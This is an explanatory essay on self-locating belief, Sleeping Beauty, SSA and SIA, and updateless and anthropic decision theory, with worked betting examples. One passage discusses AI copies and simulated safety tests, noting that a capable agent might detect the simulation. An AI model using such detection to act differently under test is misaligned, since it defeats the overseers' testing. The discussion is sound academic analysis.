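# Does updateless decision-making remove the need for a self-locating prior, or turn it into a choice of values?

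## What is a self-locating prior, and why might an AI system need one?

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is, or what time it is. Philosophers study these beliefs separately because a person can know everything about the world and still not know where in it she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) likens this to having a complete map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. In David Lewis's 1979 example, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

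In daily life a clock or a street sign usually closes the gap. It stays open when two people, or two stages of one person's life, have exactly the same memories and perceptions, because neither can observe anything the other doesn't. An agent in that position can still hold a degree of belief, or credence, about which of the two it is. A self-locating prior is the rule that sets such credences before particular evidence comes in. Philosophers have proposed several of these rules, which give different credences about who or when one is and also about plain facts, such as how a coin landed.

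### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers took up after *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) argued for one answer. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the plan beforehand. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

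Elga opens with a quick argument for each of two answers. The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty knew the coin was fair, knew she would wake up at least once, and has learned nothing new on waking. The argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only about a third of all awakenings would follow heads. But repetition alone does not settle the matter. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that the answer is 1/3 if one counts the awakenings at which Beauty is right, and 1/2 if one counts the runs of the experiment in which she is right.

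In the incubator variant, which Armstrong takes from Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in a room; on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Each person knows the set-up but not how the coin landed. She is in Beauty's position, except that she did not exist before the toss. Armstrong treats the two stories as versions of one problem, but Kierland and Monton have argued that duplicating a person is fundamentally different from duplicating one person's awakenings.

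### Two rules and what they give

The two best-known rules both start from the world prior, which is the ordinary probability an outsider would give each possible world if she ignored the fact that she exists. For Beauty, the world prior is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the agent keeps the world prior and then reasons as if she were a random draw, within each world, from the observers in her reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom she counts herself as a random member; for Beauty, take it to be all the awakenings in the experiment. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the agent reasons as if she were a random draw from all possible observers. Worlds with more observers in her situation therefore gain probability. (Bostrom used the name SIA for a supplement to SSA; the combination of the two is what most writers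 now call SIA.)

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, turns both rules into formulas. Let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who have exactly the agent's evidence, and r(w) the number in her reference class, with each awakening counting separately. Then:

- SIA: credence in w is proportional to prior(w) × n(w)
- SSA: credence in w is proportional to prior(w) × n(w) / r(w)

Under either rule the agent then divides her credence in each world equally among the positions in it that she might occupy.

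For Beauty, n is 1 on heads and 2 on tails. SIA weights heads by 1/2 × 1 and tails by 1/2 × 2, which gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 after normalizing. Under SSA, r is also 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so n/r is 1 in both worlds and each keeps its prior probability of 1/2. The tails probability is then split equally between Monday and Tuesday.

| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
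| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The same numbers hold for the incubator, with the first room in place of Monday and the second in place of Tuesday. People who use SSA are called halfers, and those who use SIA are called thirders. The labels refer to the methods, which can give other fractions in other set-ups. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God creates one person on heads and a million on tails. A halfer who wakes up there still gives heads a probability of 1/2, while a thirder gives it about one in a million.

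The last row of the table shows a consequence of each rule that is hard to accept. Nothing changes for Beauty if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night instead of Sunday. A halfer who learns that it is Monday then has credence 2/3 that a fair coin, which nobody has tossed yet, will land heads. Lewis accepted that result. A thirder avoids it, but her credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, even though she has learned nothing she did not expect to learn. Elga accepted that. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both positions and proposes a hybrid.

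### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA requires you to choose a reference class, while SIA does not. In another of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, and on tails he creates ten humans in white rooms. You wake up as a human in a white room. Under SIA your credence in heads is 1/11, since tails holds ten times as many people in your situation. Under SSA your credence depends on whether the chimpanzees belong to your reference class. If they do, you had only a one in ten chance of being human on heads, and the answer is again 1/11. If they do not, it is 1/2. SSA does not specify which class is right, and the same question arises for ants, aliens and emulated brains.

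The minimal reference class, which holds only observers who have the agent's exact evidence, might seem the least arbitrary choice. With this class, r(w) always equals n(w) in the formula, so the ratio is always 1 and the agent never shifts credence between worlds that contain at least one observer like her. But suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people either way. On tails all ten get red jackets, and on heads one gets red and nine get blue. You find yourself in a red jacket. SIA gives heads 1/11, and so does SSA with all ten people in the class, but SSA with the minimal class leaves heads at 1/2, as though the jacket's color were not evidence. Carlsmith counts this as a failure of elementary Bayesian reasoning. The minimal class does spare Beauty the awkward 2/3, since she gives heads 1/2 on waking and still gives it 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. For this reason the literature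 calls the minimal version "double halfing" and the wider one "single halfing".

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* proposes a rule outside this family, called *full non-indexical conditioning*, which does not use a random draw. The agent instead updates on the fact that somebody with exactly these memories and perceptions exists. If the two tails awakenings differ in many small details, such a person is nearly twice as likely to exist on tails, so the probability of heads is close to 1/3. If the awakenings are exact duplicates, it is 1/2.

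### May Beauty count her other choice?

Beauty needs more than a credence to decide what to do. Suppose someone offers her a bet each time she wakes. She can be fairly sure that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, since she has the same information and habits of thought on each. Her decision can then also depend on whether she may count the matching choice on the other day as a consequence of her own.

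Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. She may not count the other day's bet in her decision, because what she does on Monday does not cause what she does on Tuesday. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. She may then, in effect, count both bets, because her accepting the bet now is excellent evidence that she accepts it on the other day.

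Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, isolates the difference in a game with no coin. Beauty wakes on three successive days, forgets each awakening, and each time presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Nobody disputes that her credence should be 1/3 for each day. She is also convinced that her choices on the other two days match. Pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300 if both of those choices are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. So a causal decision theorist presses Right, and because she reasons the same way every day, she ends up with $100. An evidential decision theorist presses Left, because for her Left now means Left every day and $200, while Right now means Right every day and $100.

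So two agents with identical credences can act differently. Agents with different credences can also act alike. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. A self-locating prior alone therefore doesn't determine how an agent will behave.

### Copies of a program

These puzzles require a fantastic drug or a machine that makes people when the subject is human, but very little when it is software. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that one can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory, or place it in a simulated environment, and that each of these creates a concrete version of the puzzles. Elga specified that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep. An operator who pauses a program, saves its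 state and later restores it does exactly that to the program. An operator who starts two instances with the same code and inputs recreates the tails branch of the incubator.

People have ordinary reasons to do such things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists several: users deploy one program in many places at once, designers make a system forget private data on purpose, and somebody may simulate an agent before trusting it. Safety testing is another reason. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a test in a simulated environment is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from real use, which requires the agent also to forget whether it has already been tested. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025),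 a user who wants an agent to handle their money first runs it once in simulation and hands over the assets only if it does not steal there.

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals the simulation. That would weaken the testing cases. But two instances of a program that receive the same inputs could not use an experiment to tell which one they are, because both would run it and get the same result.

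An agent that knows the number of copies usually divides its credence evenly among them under both SSA and SIA. The two rules differ when the number is uncertain, and the choice between them can then change what the agent does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe such a case, a variant of Newcomb's problem. An agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. Beforehand, a predictor tossed a coin. On heads, the predictor decided at random whether to put a prize in the closed box. On tails, the predictor simulated the agent facing the same two boxes, and put the prize in only if the simulated agent took the closed box alone. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, counting the simulation, as in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer assigns credence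 1/4 to being the simulated copy, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

Cooper and colleagues set the prize at $1,000,000. With a prize that large, a causal decision theorist who cares only about the real payout takes only the closed box, whether their credence in being the simulated copy is 1/4 or 1/3. With a $2,500 prize, the choice depends on the credence. At 1/4, leaving the $1,000 brings an expected $625 and costs an expected $750, so the agent takes both boxes. At 1/3, it brings about $833 and costs about $667, so the agent takes only the closed box.

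An agent that uses credences about which copy it is to choose an act needs a self-locating prior. Its designer would have to supply one or leave training to produce one. SSA also requires a reference class, which might or might not include instances working on a different prompt or next year's version of the same model. Some philosophers think these credences matter for their own sake, but an agent might not need them to decide what to do. It could choose a whole policy from the outside, using the world prior and a utility function, without ever asking which copy it is. A designer might therefore be able to avoid choosing between SSA, SIA and their rivals.

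## How can an agent choose without a credence about which copy it is?

An agent can avoid the question by choosing a policy instead of an act. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet, so two copies in the same situation follow the same instruction. The agent compares policies as an outsider would, in four steps:

1. List the possible worlds and give each world w its world prior, P(w).
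2. Take a policy π and work out what happens in each world if the agent's algorithm follows π everywhere it runs there, whether that is once or a million times.
3. Give each result a utility, U(w, π), which measures how good that whole world is.
4. Multiply each utility by the world's prior, add up the products, and choose the policy with the highest sum.

As a formula, with the sum running over all the worlds:

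EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

Cooper and colleagues call this kind of sum the *ex ante* expected utility of a policy, because it measures how good the policy looks before the agent is in the situation. They contrast it with *de se* approaches, in which the agent forms beliefs about where it is and then evaluates one act at one decision point.

In their variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor chooses randomly whether to fill the closed box if a coin lands heads, and decides by simulating the agent if it lands tails. This is a good test because a causal halfer and a causal thirder disagree about it when the prize is $2,500.

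| World | P(w) | Policy: closed box only | Policy: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, prize in the box | 1/4 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Heads, no prize | 1/4 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Tails | 1/2 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Expected payout | | $1,875 | $1,625 |

The agent takes only the closed box, and it doesn't need to decide whether its probability of being the simulation is 1/4 or 1/3. If the coin lands tails, its algorithm runs twice. One run determines whether the box holds a prize and the other determines which boxes the agent takes, so the payout for tails already accounts for both.

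The causal thirder also takes the closed box, while the causal halfer takes both and loses $250 in expectation. An agent accepts a policy if, expecting to follow it everywhere else, it has no reason to depart from it now. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that a causal thirder can always accept the policy that is best in advance, provided the world responds to the agent only through exact copies of it. But a causal thirder may accept bad policies too. One of Cooper and colleagues' examples is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The thirder can accept three policies in that example, including the one with the lowest expected utility of any available, which an agent that compares policies directly can't choose.

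### Where the idea came from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed this approach in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People soon called it updateless decision theory. Dai later said that it grew out of puzzles about anthropic reasoning, or reasoning from the fact that one exists or from one's place in the world.

Dai considers an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. Dai treats the physical world as a program that may call S with input X at several points. S returns the same output for X at each point, so it is in effect choosing for all of them together. It picks the output that gives the best results across the possible world-programs, weighted by how probable each program is. S therefore doesn't need a belief about which call it is answering.

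An updateless agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the color that comes up. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After two red draws, that is 3/8, which is also what an agent gets by Bayesian updating (revising a probability in the light of evidence). The policy depends on what the AI has seen, but the AI chooses the policy using the probabilities it started with.

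AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, summarizes the theory as choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. Dai's first version did not quite do this, because it chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. Dai's later version fixes this by choosing a complete table that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents this as an algorithm that calculates the best table once, before looking at any input, and then looks up each answer in it.

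Dai then applied the theory to a case that Bostrom had used against SIA. In this case, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories of the cosmos, and their evidence favors neither. The second theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. A philosopher who uses SIA announces that the second theory is therefore about a trillion times more likely, and that nobody needs to run the experiment that would decide between them. To turn this into a decision, Dai supposed that the experiment costs a dollar and that wrongly assuming the second theory eventually kills someone.

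An updateless agent keeps the probability of each theory at 1/2. But if the second theory is true, the agent's algorithm runs in about a trillion times as many places, so its choice has about a trillion times as many consequences. Skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question, and Dai concluded that updateless decision theory generally converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. Someone with firm views about probability could adjust their ethics to fit, or vice versa. Dai had wavered between these options and acknowledged that a critic might reject the whole approach for tying knowledge so closely to morality.

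### Psy-Kosh's problem

A plan that is best from the outside can look wrong to everyone who has to carry it out. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong user, noticed that this can happen without copying or memory loss. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?* describes the case as follows.

Ten people who all want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms. The organizer tosses a fair coin. On heads, he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider"; on tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only whether they are a decider, then asks each decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", he donates $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", he donates $700 either way. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

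Before the toss, the group agrees on "nay", because "yea" brings an expected 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550 and "nay" brings $700.

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 9/10 chance of becoming one on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads, so she is now 90% confident of tails. Saying "yea" seems to bring 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, they all say "yea" whenever the organizer asks, and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

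Her 90% is correct, because if the organizer repeats the game many times, nine in ten of the people who learn they are deciders do so after tails. The problem arises when she applies that 90% to the whole donation. On tails, nine deciders each credit the full $1,000 to their own "yea", although only one donation is made. One reader of the post suggested giving each decider only her share. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so "nay" wins by the same ratio as before.

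A causal decision theorist would also object to the $910, because a decider controls only her own answer. If she expects the others to say "nay", then "nay" gives $700 and "yea" gives $10, because on tails "yea" only creates a disagreement. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" gives $910 and "nay" gives $70. Both patterns are stable, and her credence in tails doesn't help the group reach the better one.

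In the policy sum, each coin result has probability 1/2 and each donation counts once, so "nay" wins without any correction. The decider can still believe that tails is 90% likely. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post that sets out a simplified formal version of updateless choice, argues that updating is the right way to find out what the world is like, but that using the updated probabilities to calculate expected utility can give the wrong decision.

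The advance plan is harder to defend when the agent knows for certain that it has lost. Dai's 2009 post includes such a case, the "counterfactual mugging". An AI has $100. If a coin lands heads, a being called Omega asks the AI for the money. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves the AI with $5,050 on average, and refusing leaves it with $100. Yet when Omega asks for the money, the AI knows that the coin landed heads and that paying will gain it nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway. One reader of *SUDT* objected that an agent who cares only about the world it is actually in should refuse. The author agreed, but replied that preferences are part of the problem's description and that a decision theory should not correct them.

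Philosophers also disagree about whether losses like the $150 in Psy-Kosh's problem count against the person who suffers them. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves to a plan, this does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham shows that their claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

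### Armstrong's three principles

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies updateless choice to copies. For identical copies, he derives the decisions from three principles, and he thinks each is less intuitive than the one before.

*Anthropic diachronic consistency* means that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. People do this by leaving money in escrow or making a public promise, and a program that can edit its own decision procedure could do it directly. The principle allows Beauty to choose on Sunday for both of her later awakenings. Suppose she wants only to raise money for some cause, and each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Buying at £x each time gains the cause £2(1 − x) on tails and loses it £x on heads, so on Sunday she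 commits to buying at any price below £2/3. Her Monday self could not commit to a decision for Tuesday, because she will have forgotten the commitment by then.

A causal decision theorist can accept this step because Beauty's commitment on Sunday causes what she does on both days. But the people in the incubator did not exist before the toss, so they could not have committed to anything beforehand.

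Armstrong covers that case with a second principle, *irrelevant outside details*. If identical agents face identical choices, with the same probabilities and the same utility consequences, they decide the same way however the situation came about. To motivate it, he imagines that Beauty also forgets her life before Monday but keeps her preferences and her knowledge of the set-up. Someone then offers to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay, because the memories wouldn't affect what she ought to do. Under this principle, the people in the incubator can decide as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them. But the principle requires the consequences to be equally good in both cases, so someone who values a second person differently from a second awakening can accept it and still treat the two cases differently.

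The third principle, *irrelevant inside details*, is about what Armstrong calls linked decisions. For example, two identical copies facing the same offer must either both accept it or both refuse it. Suppose two situations have the same set-up and the same possible combinations of linked decisions, and each agent gets the same utility from each combination. If the agents know all this, they should decide the same way in both situations. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish copies. Each wants the gain for herself, so they want different outcomes and the first principle doesn't cover them. The third lets him compare a selfish agent with an unselfish one whose decision he has already worked out, and conclude that they must decide the same way if their utilities match.

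Armstrong expects causal decision theorists to object that the principle seems to assume evidential decision theory, because it counts only the combinations in which the copies agree. He replies that any agent, including a causal decision theorist, would want other agents and her own future copies to follow the principle. Selfish agents could therefore regard it as a deal that benefits all of them if they all keep it.

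This reply explains why a causal decision theorist would like other people to keep the deal, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep it herself, because her doing so doesn't cause others to keep it. Armstrong comes close to granting this when he imagines a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. An ancestor of all the agents would want them all to take the brand. But for an agent who is already in the situation and reasons causally, he writes, the answer is "clearly no". So unlike Beauty's plan on Sunday, the selfish case depends on reasoning that a causal decision theorist rejects.

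### Agents that are not identical

The three principles apply only to exact copies. To cover other agents, Armstrong defines a linking as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if two agents who both believe it make decisions that fit it.

Suppose two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike. Each sees that cooperating means mutual cooperation, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false. The first belief is a self-confirming linking, because holding it makes it true. An ADT agent looks for such linkings and adopts them with any agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility given those linkings, still using the world priors.

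Armstrong's example with agents who differ uses the £1 coupon again. Both agents still want to raise money for the same cause, but each may also like the coupon's color enough to find it worth an extra 5 pence. The chance of this is one half for each agent, whatever the other's taste. Neither gets anything out of the other's enjoyment of the color. Consider the belief that they will both make the same decision:

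- Below £2/3, an agent who believes this buys whether or not she likes the color. Both agents buy, so the belief is true.
- Above £2/3 plus 5 pence, or about 72 pence, an agent who believes it refuses even if she likes the color. Both agents refuse, and again the belief is true.
- Just above £2/3, an agent who believes it buys if she likes the color and refuses if she doesn't. The two agents may have different tastes, so the belief can be false.

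The agents can therefore treat their decisions as linked when the price is outside the narrow range from £2/3 to 72 pence, but not when it is inside. Within that range, neither can count on the other to buy, so the coupon is worth less to each. Neither buys it, so they do act alike, but only because they don't assume that they will.

More than one linking can be self-confirming in the same situation. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory amounts to accepting the linking that the other agent will act as though the two decisions were independent. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma believe that, both betray, just as they expected. An agent therefore can't choose a linking just by checking that it would come true. Armstrong presents ADT as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory. He also assumes that the agents have already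 agreed how to divide their gains, and leaves aside cases where a linking is likely but not certain.

### What the agent still needs

An updateless agent still needs a prior over possible worlds. For Beauty this is easy, because she knows the coin is fair. It is harder for an agent that must assign a probability to every way the universe might be, and whoever builds it must choose the prior it keeps permanently.

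The agent also needs a view about which other decisions are linked to its own. Cooper and colleagues define *ex ante* utility in the evidential way, by conditioning on the agent's policy, so anything that varies with the policy counts. A causal planner counts only what its commitment would cause. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes after reading the agent's DNA at birth, a causal planner that makes its plan at any later date still takes both boxes. AlephNeil discusses a related case, in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. On his reading, an updateless agent chooses its own source code from scratch, so it ignores the supposed link between the lesion and its choice, and smokes. One reader thought that reframing the case to get the right answer was "cheating".

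When two programs have different code, the agent has to judge what one computation implies about the other before running either. Dai left that judgment to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the underlying problem open. Researchers still work with more than one version of the theory. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies several while looking for conditions under which an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards.

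Finally, the agent needs a utility function that ranks whole worlds. This is simple in Psy-Kosh's problem, because all ten people want the same thing and there is only one donation to count. But if the coupon pays each of Beauty's copies personally, then on tails two identical people each gain £1 minus the price. To value that world, the agent could add the two gains, average them, or count only one copy's gain. The formula works with any of these values, but the most the agent will pay for the coupon depends on which one it uses.

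## Which betting odds follow from total, average and impersonal values?

The highest price Beauty should pay for the tails coupon depends on her values. In *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) sorts agents by what they care about and gives each a slogan. An impersonal agent, whom he calls "selfless", cares about some state of the world rather than anyone's welfare, including her own ("Save the rainforests"). A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare ("Every happy child is a gift to the world"). An average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people ("We must increase per capita GDP"). He also describes selfish agents, whose odds depend on which copies they count as themselves.

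### The price of the coupon

Suppose Beauty pays £x for the £1 coupon each time she wakes. She loses £x on heads, and on tails she gains £(1 − x) twice. All these agents accept these payoffs and give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so they can disagree only about how to value the two gains on tails.

The impersonal Beauty, who acts for her cause, buys at any price x below £2/3. Her expected gain, ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, falls to zero at that price.

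A total utilitarian values the money because it makes the coupon holder better off. On tails two people each gain £(1 − x), and she adds their gains, so the formula comes out the same. She doesn't have to care about strangers to bet this way. Armstrong notes that she could want a chocolate bar for herself and not for Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind which of her copies gets it. Someone who cared about everybody would also have to count the seller, whose losses would cancel her gains. Armstrong therefore has a machine without consciousness sell the coupons, and supposes that the bet creates or destroys value instead of transferring it.

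An agent who averages over her copies counts the gain on tails as £(1 − x), because that is what each copy gets. Her expected gain is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

so she buys only below £1/2.

| Values | Counted loss on heads | Counted gain on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal cause | x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Total over copies | x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average over copies | x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

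A thirder and a halfer would pay these same prices if each considered only the coupon in front of her, since such an agent pays up to her credence in tails. Armstrong therefore calls the first two agents "SIA-like" and the averaging agent "SSA-like", although none of the three uses a self-locating credence.

The number of copies should be counted only once. A thirder who gives tails a credence of 2/3 and also counts both coupons has an expected gain of 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x at price x, so she pays up to 80 pence. At 75 pence she loses 75 pence on heads and gains 50 pence on tails, an average loss of 12.5 pence per experiment. An evidential halfer also counts both coupons, but her credence in tails is only 1/2, so she pays only up to £2/3, the same as a thirder who counts one coupon.

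Impersonal values give thirder odds only when each copy's success adds something to the result. Armstrong assumes that the cause benefits equally from every pound. If the cause could use the profit from only one coupon, the second gain on tails would be worthless and the highest price would fall to £1/2. Psy-Kosh's charity game is like this, because the organizer makes a single donation however many deciders there are.

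### Bystanders

So far the averaging agent has ignored everyone except her copies. Now let her average also include Ω other people, who have nothing to do with the experiment and exist however the coin lands. The population is 1 + Ω on heads and 2 + Ω on tails, so buying the coupon changes the expected average by

½ × 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) − ½ × x/(1 + Ω)

This is zero when x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

| Bystanders (Ω) | People on heads | People on tails | Highest price |
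|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | £0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | £0.57 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | £0.65 |
| 100 | 101 | 102 | £0.66 |

Only the number of bystanders affects the odds, because they neither gain nor lose from the bet and their happiness makes no difference. Creating a second Beauty may raise or lower the average, but it does so whether or not she buys the coupon. Without bystanders, tails doubles both the number of winners and the population, so the average gain stays the same. With 100 bystanders, tails still doubles the number of winners but raises the population by only about 1%, so the average gain nearly doubles.

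Armstrong calls this "closely analogous" to SSA's dependence on its reference class, and in this bet the two effects are equal. Under SSA, a world's weight is its prior multiplied by n/r, the fraction of the reference class that shares the agent's evidence. If n copies of an average utilitarian each gain a pound in a world where N people count toward the average, the average rises by n/N pounds. She therefore weights a pound per copy in that world by the prior multiplied by n/N. If her average covers the same people as the halfer's reference class, she and the halfer pay the same price for the bet. A total utilitarian doesn't divide by N, so her weight is the prior multiplied by n, which is the SIA formula.

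An average utilitarian must therefore decide who belongs in the average, just as someone who uses SSA must decide who belongs in the reference class. Her question may be easier, because she can ask whose welfare matters. A chimpanzee can suffer, which is a reason to include it in the average, but it is hard to see what would put it in the reference class, as something a human might have been. The more beings she includes, though, the less she bets like a halfer. Tarsney, in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, estimates very conservatively that about 6.6 × 10^18 mammals have lived in the past 66 million years. If she averages over all of them, the price she pays falls short of £2/3 by less than a billionth of a billionth of a pound. An agent who pays £1/2 is averaging over her own copies alone, which is not what most people mean by average utilitarianism.

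Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general result of this kind. When an unaffected background population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes the same way as *critical-level utilitarianism*, which subtracts a fixed amount for each person from total welfare. Here that amount is the average welfare of the background population. Beauty's purchase doesn't change how many people exist if the coin lands heads or if it lands tails, so the subtraction doesn't affect her choice, and as an average utilitarian she would pay the same price as a total utilitarian.

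Many philosophers think that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to how we evaluate it. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory *separable* if one can compare two outcomes while ignoring everybody who exists in both. Total utilitarianism is separable, but average utilitarianism is not. According to the best-known complaint, the "Egyptology objection", if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Grill proposed in 2023 to average within each generation and then add up the averages. Beauty could then ignore the dead, because her bet affects only her own generation's average, but she would still have to count her contemporaries. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears similarly argue that Grill's view answers only the most literal form of the objection, since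 the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Multiplying by the number of copies has a small effect when there are two, but an enormous one in Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher case, where a philosopher tells physicists to skip their experiment. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe has a trillion observers and the larger has a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, even when experiments favor the smaller one.

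These odds depend on the number of philosophers, not just the number of observers. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would favor the larger universe by a factor of a trillion trillion, but any given observer there would be a trillion trillion times less likely to be the philosopher, so the two factors would cancel. Armstrong therefore supposes that the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion, all of whom make the same decision.

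Like Dai's updateless agent, a total utilitarian philosopher who follows ADT keeps the probability of each universe at 1/2 but counts every copy's winnings, so he will risk up to a trillion trillion pounds to gain one. An average utilitarian accepts only even odds. He can average over the philosophers or over all the observers with the same result, because one observer in a trillion is a philosopher in either universe. Extra people pushed Beauty's price toward £2/3 because their number was the same on heads and on tails. Here their number grows in proportion to the number of philosophers, so they don't change the odds he accepts.

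Armstrong concludes that the total utilitarian's bet is no longer paradoxical, which is partly right. The philosopher no longer claims to have discovered a fact about physics by reasoning alone, and can agree with the physicists that the theories are equally likely. His reason for the enormous factor is also easier to defend. Total utilitarianism already held, for reasons unrelated to cosmology, that a benefit to a trillion trillion people is a trillion trillion times as good as the same benefit to one. Someone who uses SIA has to defend the same factor as evidence about the universe's size.

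Armstrong's account also suggests why people react differently to Beauty and the philosopher, even though the two cases have the same structure. People tend to assume that Beauty cares about her other awakenings and that the philosopher is betting for himself. If so, some of the outrage at the philosopher comes from imagining him risking a fortune to win a single pound for himself.

The total utilitarian's conduct doesn't change, however. Suppose the physicists' experiment is wrong one time in a million, and it indicates that the universe is small. If the universe is small, about one philosopher sees this result. If it is large, the expected number who see it by mistake is a million trillion. The total utilitarian therefore keeps betting on the large universe, at odds of up to a million trillion to one. He also won't pay a pound for an experiment that never errs, unless it would save him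 from losing more than a trillion trillion pounds in the small universe. A causal decision theorist who uses SIA has the same thresholds, so a physicist who objected to the philosopher's behavior, and not just to his reasoning, still has the same objection.

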